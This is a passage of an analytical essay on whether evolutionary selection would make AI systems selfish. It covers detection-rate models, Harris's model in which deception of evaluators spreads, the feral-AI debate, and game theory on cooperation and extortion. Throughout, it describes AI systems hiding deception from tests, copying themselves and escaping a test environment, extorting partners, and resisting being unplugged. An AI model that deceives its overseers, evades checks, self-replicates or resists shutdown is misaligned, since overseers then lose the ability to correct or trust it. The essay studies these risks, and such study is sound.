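If developers delete 10 per cent of the unscrupulous agents each round, their number takes 69 rounds to halve. At 20 per cent it takes six. If developers delete only 5 per cent, the unscrupulous agents still become a majority, but in round 50 instead of round 24, when they would without deletions. Repairing agents also reduces the number of unscrupulous agents only above a rate of 9.1 per cent a round. Below that threshold, repairs work better than deletions because each repaired agent adds to the number of scrupulous agents. Repairing 5 per cent a round kept the unscrupulous agents in the minority.

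Catching one agent in ten does not sound very demanding, but the threshold rises with the growth advantage. If unscrupulous agents doubled each round, developers would have to remove more than half of them each time. Developers have at least shown that they will act on bad behaviour when they see it. Boudry and Friederich observe that companies hurried to correct chatbots that had encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave his wife.

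### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich address the worry that firms in a commercial race might not bother to remove profitable agents. They cite two industries in which competition did not erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because engineers learned more, governments regulated, and passengers avoided airlines they thought dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, even counting its accidents, although early critics expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

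Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can guard against each one. A general AI system could cause harm in ways nobody has listed, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous, but people still directed it by choosing which plants to keep.

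The comparison with airlines is weaker when an AI system serves its user by harming other people, a problem they don't discuss. Passengers and airlines both want the plane to land safely. But a firm whose AI purchasing agent misleads suppliers is a satisfied customer, and the suppliers who lose money have no say in whether the firm renews the agent's licence. Customers' preferences will protect people from AI that harms its own users, but may not protect anyone else unless courts or regulators make the firm pay.

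Boudry and Friederich's argument that developers need not select for selfishness is much stronger when selfishness means an AI turning on its owners. As they say, even a hostile government has no use for a weapon that might attack it. But Hendrycks's definition of selfish behaviour also covers harm to outsiders, which a developer might want.

### When developers see only good conduct

Developers, like breeders, can remove only the traits they notice, and Hendrycks warns that AI agents might hide their selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would try to hide it, but they object that this scenario starts with an agent that is already selfish, so it can't explain where the selfishness came from.

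Boudry and Friederich are right that hiding a selfish goal doesn't explain how the goal arose. But an agent can have a reason to deceive without having a selfish goal. They call an AI system selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and potentially its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals. The theorem-prover has no such goal. It might still hide its indifference to people, because developers who noticed would replace it with something that proved fewer theorems. Boudry and Friederich put this kind of reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, outside the scope of their paper, so their answer about deception is incomplete.

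Selection also does not require the agents to reason. Some moths have wing patterns that deceive predators, though the moths don't know this. Likewise, tests that remove only the AI systems that cheat in obvious ways would let those that cheat less detectably spread, whether or not the systems want anything.

Boudry and Friederich also reply that a Darwinian story needs selfishness to build up over many generations of AI systems without provoking the developers to select against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect that. A variation on the market example shows how it could happen. Suppose 90 of the 100 unscrupulous agents are clumsy and 10 are careful. Each round, both kinds grow in number by 10 per cent, and then developers catch 20 per cent of the clumsy agents but only 2 per cent of the careful ones.

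| | Clumsy | Careful | Total unscrupulous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After round 13 | 17 | 27 | 44 |
| After round 31 | 2 | 103 | 104 |

(The figures are rounded, so they don't always add up exactly.)

At first developers remove about 18 per cent of the unscrupulous agents, twice the threshold, and their number falls for 13 rounds. It then rises, and by round 60 the unscrupulous agents outnumber the scrupulous ones. For most of this time the developers would find their own records reassuring. They would catch about 20 agents in the first round but only two or three in round 31, even though there are then slightly more unscrupulous agents than at the start.

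The example depends on the assumptions that copies of careful agents stay careful and that the tests never improve. If developers learned to catch 10 per cent of the careful agents, the number of careful agents would also fall. The outcome depends on whether tests improve faster than the agents' ability to pass them, which we can't tell from the idea of domestication.

### Cowen's demand for a model

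The original debate lacked this kind of arithmetic. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal argument alone, although evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* names two ideas he wanted a model to include.

One argument is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Some customers might choose ruthless agents, but Cowen doubted that most would, since most employers don't look for ruthless assistants.

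The other comes from the economics of contracts. A principal, such as an employer, often can't watch how hard an agent works, so it has to pay by results. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can in theory get the best possible outcome, for instance by charging the agent a fixed fee and letting it keep all the profit. The agent then gains or loses from every decision it makes. An agent that dislikes risk would want a steadier income, which would give it less reason to work hard. Cowen thought people could offer AI systems contracts like these for a while, and stop investing in the ones that shirked.

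His complaint was reasonable, but neither idea solves the problem of deception. People copy what seems to please them, and a contract that rewards results also rewards faked ones. A contract also depends on the AI system wanting something that people can give it or withhold.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, offers a model that includes Cowen's first idea, though not his second. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, imagines AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. This amount is the system's fitness. If yₘ(t) is the quantity of program m in generation t, the quantity of program n in the next generation is

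yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. Here fₘ is the fitness that people assign to program m, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n as its successor. People control f. They don't control Q, because the successors that a program designs follow from its code.

In biology, mutations are small and can reverse, so a population can settle into a balance between mutation and selection. But an AI system might design a successor almost entirely unlike itself. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, so a lineage would practically never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore models evolution as a tree that never loops back.

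Average fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose, and fitness falls for ever. What counts in the long run is the quality of a program's whole line of descendants, which Harris measures with a *lineage exponent*. If Z(s) is the total quantity of a program's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program, the lineage exponent is the value that

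Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 0.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. In the first generation, A leaves four times as many descendants as B. But A's lineage exponent is 1.1 and B's is 1.2, so B has more descendants from generation 17 onwards. A developer who judged the two programs by their own performance would wrongly pick A. A child's lineage exponent can be lower than its parent's but never higher, because all of the child's descendants are also the parent's.

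To guarantee progress, Harris adds a *locking condition*. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, f*, Harris proves that average fitness approaches f*. His proof compares two groups:

1. Choose a level a that is below f* but above (1 − η)f*.
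2. Some locked programs have a fitness above a, so their number multiplies by more than a in each generation.
3. The rest of the population multiplies by at most a. An unlocked program might have a fitness above a, but at least a fraction η of its offspring join the locked group, so what remains multiplies by no more than (1 − η)f*.
4. The locked programs above a therefore take over. Since a can be as close to f* as we like, average fitness approaches f*.

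Harris then splits fitness into a part that a program earns by real capability and a part that it earns by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that programs pass on capability and deception independently. Suppose capability can add up to 10 units to a program's fitness, and deception up to 3. A program can reach the maximum fitness of 13 only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible. Under the locking condition, average fitness approaches 13, so the population ends up with both traits.

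This is awkward for Boudry and Friederich. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power every program's successors get, so the systems are domesticated throughout, yet deception still spreads. None of the programs needs a selfish goal or any understanding of its situation. The result does depend on the assumption that deception increases fitness on balance. If people caught deceivers so often that deception reduced their fitness overall, f_D would be negative for every deceptive program and, by the same theorem, deception would die out. The model can't show whether the assumption holds, which is the same question as whether developers catch more than 9.1 per cent.

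High fitness doesn't guarantee good results for people either. If one rare program could do unlimited harm, the expected outcome might be terrible even with nearly all the others at the top fitness level.

Harris suggests that people could allocate computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than by human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. However, much of what people want from AI, such as honest advice, is hard to score without human judgement. Scoring by benchmarks also carries the risk described by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that selecting for cognitive capacity may erode control.

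The model's programs can't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do. They also can't merge their code, although Boudry and Friederich describe borrowing between designs as one of the main differences between AI and animals.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

Boudry thought the distinction between breeders and ecosystems in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) was close to his own distinction between domestication and blind selection. The remaining dispute was how near AI had come to blind selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry examines one of the paper's examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. In this system, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the versions that do well on tests become the parents of new versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such techniques are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that human designers chose the tests,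 so people still decide which agents reproduce.

He contrasts it with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody chose which programs survived, and parasites evolved. Tierra shows what blind selection can do to software, but it ran in a closed environment, so it doesn't show that commercial AI is subject to such selection.

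Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also objected that domestication assumes central control. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, thousands of users can modify it and pass it on. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. This answer works if the users' tastes differ, but if most of them want profit or attention, they may all push AI in the same direction. Boudry compares an AI system that users breed to be addictive with cigarettes, whose harm comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution. This is a sound point about the cause, but an addictive product harms its users either way.

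He condensed these arguments into a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, titled *Domesticated, not feral*. In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues stress that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A fault that appears once in a million uses has about a 1 per cent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but it would appear about a thousand times in a billion uses. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by breaking into other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

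Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. This is true, but a powerful AI could do much more damage than a dog, and a rare flaw that its developer misses could be repeated in a billion copies.

The two sides disagree most about deception. Boudry thinks a language model that lies or threatens blackmail in a test is only continuing a story, because it learned from text by people who lie and make threats. He says deception in biology serves the survival or reproduction of the deceiver's genes. A deployed language model has no such stake, since its spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He adds that people use the word "goal" for both the lasting drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets that programmers give to software.

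He may well be right that today's models have no selfish drives, but two parts of his argument are weaker than they look. If users prefer flattering falsehoods, and developers train the next model on those preferences, then successful deception affects which traits continue, as Harris's model describes. And if a language model can pick up the habits of liars from human writing, then it has inherited something from evolved creatures, and intelligence is less cleanly separated from survival than Zador and LeCun supposed. A model that imitates a blackmailer can harm its victim even if it has no selfish drive.

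Boudry also argues that deception reduces a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive. Evidence could test this claim against Harris's model. Boudry is probably right about deception that companies discover, but undiscovered deception is harder to assess.

The three researchers had appealed to the precautionary principle, and Boudry replies that caution also harms people. He says that opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies vitamin A, left tens of thousands of people with stunted growth or blindness. But he accepts that catastrophes nobody could reverse might need a special rule.

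### Systems that reproduce without people

Boudry and Friederich always made their reassurance conditional on people controlling how AI systems reproduce, since an animal population goes feral when people lose control of its reproduction. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army walling off a vast jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to build more robots like themselves.

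Boudry thinks some AI systems are bound to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. A reader of his later essay thought the boundary had already begun to break down, citing a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an AI system can escape its confinement, but the agents weren't feral by the usual test for domestication, because people still decided which models to train and copy. Whether a system could evolve is a separate question, and Rana and Singh want risk assessments to cover it for the whole system around a model, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is.

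Feral AI would start with the traits that developers had given it. Another reader reminded Boudry that feral dogs, though more aggressive than pets, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave a species poorly suited to life in the wild, but that many have survived there anyway. How long feral software stayed docile would depend on how quickly it evolved, and a program could go through more generations in a year than dogs have since people first kept them.

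People would try to remove programs that copy themselves, and the survivors would tend to be the ones that were hardest to remove, just as antibiotics tend to leave behind the most resistant bacteria. People would also have to remove a larger share of these programs than in the market to stop them spreading. If a program made ten copies of itself each round, people would have to destroy more than 90 per cent of the copies every round.

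Boudry doubts that this would be catastrophic. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He acknowledges one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but expects feral AI to face capable, obedient AI systems on our side. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while the programs need people to keep the power stations running. The AI systems on our side could protect us only if they really were obedient, which again raises the problem of telling good conduct from the appearance of it. Boudry nevertheless agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents.

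People could also lose control of AI's reproduction without any system escaping, if advanced systems took over the design of their successors, as Hendrycks expects. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would not be blind selection, because such systems would have more foresight than any breeder. They think a superintelligence would be unlikely to leave its future to trial and error. That removes one reason to expect selfish goals, but the systems would choose by their own standards, and how well people fared would depend on those standards.

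## The view that cooperators outcompete selfish agents

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection would favour selfishness if people lost control of which AI systems multiply. Many game theorists and biologists doubt this. An agent that exploits its partners has to keep finding new ones, whereas two agents that cooperate can benefit from each other for as long as they keep interacting.

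### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod, a political scientist, invited experts on game theory to write computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit for tat, the simplest entry, and it came first with an average of 504. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first.

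Axelrod sent out these results and held a second tournament. It drew sixty-two entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and several tried to improve on tit for tat. This time the players didn't know how long a match would last. If players know which round is the last, they have a reason to defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the round before then can't influence what happens in the last one, so they have a reason to defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Rapoport entered tit for tat again and won again.

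Tit for tat won the first tournament without outscoring any opponent. It defects only after its partner has defected, so the best it can do in any match is draw. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) ranked the programs in that tournament by matches won, and tit for tat came last. The paper also tried every way of dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won only 11 per cent of these 756,756 tournaments, while another program won 30 per cent. So tit for tat owed its victory partly to the format. This does little to support selfishness, though, because the eight nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the tournaments between them.

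Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code for the second tournament working and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and gives up on opponents that seem random or hostile.

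Tit for tat did much worse in a more varied field. Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a tournament of 272 programs, and the best of them, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Computers had tuned most of the leading programs by trial and error. The overall winner cooperated in 76 per cent of its moves, against an average of 63 per cent for the whole field. The leading programs cooperated with one another and appear to have exploited the weaker ones. This supports the view that conditional cooperators win, but it also suggests that weaker players may not share in the benefits.

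Mistakes also hurt tit for tat. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident changes the pattern. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves in the original field, tit for tat fell out of the top ten and the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The new winner cooperated slightly less often than average.

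None of these programs cares about its opponent. Their designers wanted points, and many found that cooperating was a good way to get them. The tournaments therefore count against premise 1, that selfish strategies gain more, but they don't show that the winners have unselfish goals.

### How cooperation spreads

In a tournament, every program has the same number of entries. Under selection, successful strategies become more common, so how well a strategy does depends on how common each strategy already is. If the earlier example instead has a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one, the average totals are the same as before. Two constant defectors earn an average of 10 points each, because they get 1 point a round for an average of ten rounds.

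| | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **A constant defector earns** | 14 | 10 |

If a fraction p of the population plays tit for tat, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random, the average scores are

tit for tat: 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p

constant defector: 14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p

Tit for tat does better than defection when more than 1 agent in 17 plays it (17p > 1). In a market of 1,000 agents, 59 would be enough. If half the agents play tit for tat, they average 19.5 points and the defectors average 12, even though the defectors win every match against tit for tat.

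With fewer than 59, the defectors do better and tit for tat dies out. A population can therefore get stuck in either state. Axelrod points out that cooperators can escape from the bad one if they deal with one another more often than chance would allow. A few tit-for-tat players in a huge population of defectors need

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10

where p is now the share of their own dealings that they have with one another. This is true when p exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A few firms that preferred to trade among themselves could manage that. A cluster of defectors can't do the same to a population of tit-for-tat players, because a defector earns 14 from them and 10 from another defector, and both are less than 30.

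Whether cooperating with tit for tat is the best strategy depends on w, the chance of another round. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) in total and constant defection earns 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperation earns more if w is above 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − w²). Constant cooperation earns more than this only if w is above 2/3. Axelrod proves that if neither constant defection nor alternation earns more than constant cooperation against tit for tat, no other strategy does.

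Axelrod also used the scores from his second tournament to simulate selection, letting each program's share of the population grow or shrink according to its results. One program, HARRINGTON, had finished in the top fifteen even though it wasn't nice. It spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, but then those programs began to die out, and by generation 1,000 HARRINGTON was extinct too. This shows how exploitation can defeat itself, but Axelrod's simulation never added new victims. A dishonest trader can last much longer in a market where inexperienced customers arrive every day.

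Cooperation of this kind can arise even between enemies. In the First World War, the same units often faced each other across the trenches for long periods, and Axelrod argues that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many aimed to miss, or left the enemy's ration wagons alone, as long as the other side did the same. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, to show what they could do if they had to. When one side broke the understanding, the other might fire back two or three times as much. The high commands hated this cooperation, which came at the expense of their plans, and tried to stop it.

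### Nowak's five rules

Repeated dealings between the same two agents are only one way for cooperation to survive. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak describes five in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) and gives a simple inequality for each. In all of them, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give someone else a benefit b.

| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
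| Direct reciprocity | b/c > 1/w | w is the chance that the same two agents meet again |
| Indirect reciprocity | b/c > 1/q | q is the chance of knowing another agent's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k is the average number of neighbours an agent has |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups |
| Kin selection | b/c > 1/r | r is the degree of relatedness |

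If the giver of a favour loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, direct reciprocity requires the probability of meeting again, w, to be more than 1/3. A defector would get 3 from a reciprocator once and then nothing. A cooperator would gain 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w), which is more than 3 when w exceeds 1/3. Like the thresholds for tit for tat, this is the condition for reciprocators to resist defectors. It doesn't establish whether a few reciprocators could take over a population of defectors.

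Indirect reciprocity needs more than a 1 in 3 chance that others know an agent's record. A defector still gets the favour from anyone who hasn't heard about the defection. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, found that direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff matrix, so reputation can have the same effect as a second meeting.

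People also need a rule for judging reputation from conduct. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition among such rules. The simple rule that emerged gives a good reputation to those who help the good or refuse to help the bad, and a bad reputation to those who do the reverse. Under this rule, an agent that mistreats someone loses its good reputation only if the victim had a good reputation too. The rule would therefore not protect people in a society of AI systems that classed people as bad.

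In network reciprocity, agents deal only with their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters in which they mostly benefit one another. If a favour gives the recipient three times what the giver loses, cooperation spreads only if agents have fewer than three neighbours on average. Farmers along a river could meet this condition, but software agents can deal with thousands of others, so network reciprocity will probably do little to help them cooperate. With the same favour, group selection helps cooperation spread if the maximum size of a group is less than twice the number of groups, because having many small groups gives cooperative groups more chances to replace uncooperative ones.

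Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favors helping in the example only when relatedness is above 1/3, so siblings (1/2) qualify and cousins (1/8) don't. Exact copies of an AI system, with a relatedness of 1, would help one another whenever the benefit was greater than the cost.

The rules make premise 1 look far too simple, but they don't specify who will cooperate with whom. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies all five mechanisms to tumours, where cells that cooperate well with each other harm the patient.

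### Extortion

The best counterexample to the hopeful view came from William Press and Freeman Dyson in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' scores. If X and Y average s_X and s_Y points a round in a very long match, X can make sure that

α s_X + β s_Y + γ = 0

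whatever Y does. X chooses the numbers α, β and γ, within limits. Press and Dyson called these strategies "zero-determinant", after the mathematics in their proof.

An extortioner uses this power to take a fixed multiple of its partner's gains. Let a player's surplus be its average score minus the 1 point a round it would get if both always defected. The extortioner enforces

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

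where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, X's surplus is always three times Y's.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that X can guarantee this without controlling Y's moves. The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. After each round, X subtracts three times Y's surplus from its own and divides the result by 26 to keep it small enough to use in a probability. If X cooperated in that round, it then adds 1. The result is the probability that X cooperates in the next round.

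| Last round | X's surplus − 3 × Y's surplus | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Over a long match, X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so the changes must average zero. Each change is 1/26 of the number in the middle column, which must therefore also average zero. That average equals X's surplus minus three times Y's, so X's surplus must be three times Y's. Y's moves affect how often each row of the table comes up, but they can't change this result.

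If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 ≈ 3.73 points, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and Y averages (7 × 3)/11 ≈ 1.91. Y could punish X by defecting, but only by lowering its own score. Y's best reply is to always cooperate, so a partner that only learns which moves raise its own score will learn to do that.

### Why extortioners tend to lose in large populations

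An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. Each plays to get three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both have none, so each ends up with 1 point a round. Tit for tat keeps the two scores in a long match equal, so an extortioner gets only 1 point a round against it too. In a population of these two kinds, extortioners therefore never earn more than 1 point a round, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 whenever they meet each other.

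Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, summarise earlier work as showing that extortion spreads quickly if players can imitate whoever is doing better, and that this makes it unstable. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often. In Adami and Hintze (2012), *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, extortioners lose out to fairly common strategies and evolve into less coercive ones.

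Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players usually copied successful players and occasionally tried something new. Extortion did well in very small populations, but with the payoffs used in the study, it lost its advantage once there were more than about ten players. Strategies like "win-stay, lose-shift" did better. This strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Larger populations also had higher average scores.

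Population size matters because an extortioner, like a constant defector, can beat its rival without earning much. In a population of two, an extortioner with 3.73 points outscores its victim with 1.91, so the victim may copy it. The extortioner would look just as successful with 1.5 points to the victim's 1.2, but in a large population any pair of cooperators would be doing better.

Extortioners can even help cooperators take over. In a population of constant defectors, extortioners do no worse than the defectors, so they may spread by luck. Hilbe and colleagues found that once defectors became rare, the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift could take over if the population was large enough.

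Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found zero-determinant strategies that do much better by being generous. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that in all but the smallest populations these strategies resist replacement and can themselves replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy. A generous player enforces

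s_X − 3 = χ(s_Y − 3)

which means that it bears more than its share of any shortfall from full cooperation. If χ is 2 and Y averages half a point less than 3, X averages a whole point less. X never outscores Y, but two such players settle into full cooperation. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from an earlier tournament of Stewart and Plotkin's to Axelrod's second one, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first.

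### Where extortion lasts

Adami and Hintze found that extortioners can be stable if they recognise one another, because they can then cooperate among themselves and extort everyone else. In nature this would require some reliable mark, but copies of an AI system might easily recognise one another by exchanging a password or noticing that they reason alike. This is the most worrying exception, because it removes the main reason extortion fails in large populations.

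Extortion can also last when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, or animals and the microbes that live inside them, because extortioners on the same side never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that the side that evolved more slowly gained the advantage. The faster side kept adapting to its partners' current behaviour, so it learned to cooperate with extortioners, while the slower side stuck to its demands. In one simulation, the slower side got more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

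People could be on either side. If AI systems went through a new generation every week and human laws changed once a decade, people would be the stubborn side. But a company might keep the same bargaining agent for years while its customers gradually learned that resisting it cost them money. The model also assumes that each side can still hurt the other by defecting.

Experiments with people suggest that victims of extortion don't always fight back. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a study in which people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. When the games were long and people knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs outscored the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. People may have seen no point in punishing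 a machine to change its behavior. This result counts against the claim that exploiters soon run out of victims, although each person faced a fixed program rather than a population in which strategies could spread or die out.

Prizes for doing better than others can also protect extortion, as *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports. A firm would be offering such a prize if it gave its most profitable trading agent control of the other agents' budgets.

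### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperation within a group can coexist with hostility to outsiders. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a model of how the two might have evolved together in early humans. According to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, the model's agents differ in two independent ways. An agent may or may not be an altruist, who pays a personal cost to benefit the group. It is also either tolerant or parochial, and parochial agents avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke conflicts with them.

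Altruism and parochialism both put an agent at a disadvantage within its group, so tolerant non-altruists should gradually take over. War changes this, because groups with more altruists tend to win. In an invented example, group A has 80 altruists and 20 others, and group B has the reverse, so half of all the agents are altruists. In each generation, an altruist leaves 10 per cent fewer descendants than a non-altruist in the same group. If the groups remain at peace and keep their sizes, after one generation the altruists' share falls to about 78 per cent in A and 18 per cent in B, or 48 per cent overall. But if A conquers B and A's descendants settle B's land, altruists make up about 78 per cent of the whole population.

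In Choi and Bowles's simulations, neither altruism nor parochialism could survive by itself, but the two could evolve together. Altruism spread only through wars, which parochial agents started, and parochialism was an advantage only if the group had enough altruists to win. In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) call the combination "in-group love" and "out-group hate" and trace the idea to Darwin.

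The model shows only that this could have happened. According to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, studies of real societies give mixed evidence on whether the two traits go together. In *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) consider it unclear how the combination evolved in people, though they review evidence that chimpanzees also cooperate and stick together when another group threatens them.

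Even if cooperators outcompete selfish agents, powerful AI systems might not be good to people, because they could cooperate well with each other and treat people as the other group. The model doesn't require the groups to divide that way, though. A company's staff and its AI systems could form one group, and a rival company's staff and systems another. People would then have AI allies, but the conflict might be more dangerous.

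### What cooperation needs

Reciprocity needs repeated interaction, or some substitute for it. Axelrod cites manufacturers on the edge of bankruptcy, whose best customers suddenly refuse to pay and complain about the quality of the goods because they no longer expect to need the manufacturer. An AI agent that opened an account for a single sale and then closed it would, from the start, have the same incentive not to cooperate. So would an agent that expected to be safe from retaliation within a year.

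Reputation can replace repeated interaction, but only if agents know how others have behaved. Axelrod's players recognise their partners and remember every move. An agent that could return under a new name after each fraud would escape the retaliation that makes tit for tat work. A name would also be a poor guide to behaviour if a thousand copies with different instructions shared it. An agent with visible dispositions wouldn't need a record, since others would know in advance how it would behave.

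Finally, a partner must be able to reward cooperation or punish defection. The snipers' holes in the cottage walls mattered because the snipers could also have shot anyone who saw them. If B can neither withhold anything A wants nor harm A, A gets 5 points a round by exploiting B, whatever B does. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, A can expect 50 points in total from exploiting B and 30 from cooperating. A longer relationship widens this gap, from 20 points to 200 when the chance of another round is 99 per cent. Reciprocity with B then gives A no reason to hold back, and any restraint would have to come from A's own goals or from third parties with more power than B.

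## The view that success reveals little about final goals

Even if selfish behaviour wins resources and influence, premise 3 also requires an inference from what successful agents do to what they want. Many people who expect catastrophe from AI reject that inference. They think agents with almost any final goal would gather resources and protect themselves, so we can learn little about an agent's final goal from the fact that it became powerful.

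Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents have selfish goals, and 95 of them gather resources aggressively. If 80 per cent of the other 900 do the same, then 815 agents gather resources aggressively, and fewer than 12 per cent of those have selfish goals, barely more than the 10 per cent in the whole group. If only 20 per cent of the others did so, the figure would be about 35 per cent. This view therefore depends on how often unselfish goals also lead agents to gather resources aggressively.

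### Why most goals call for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, and also to break into other computers and copy itself onto them. He compares it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

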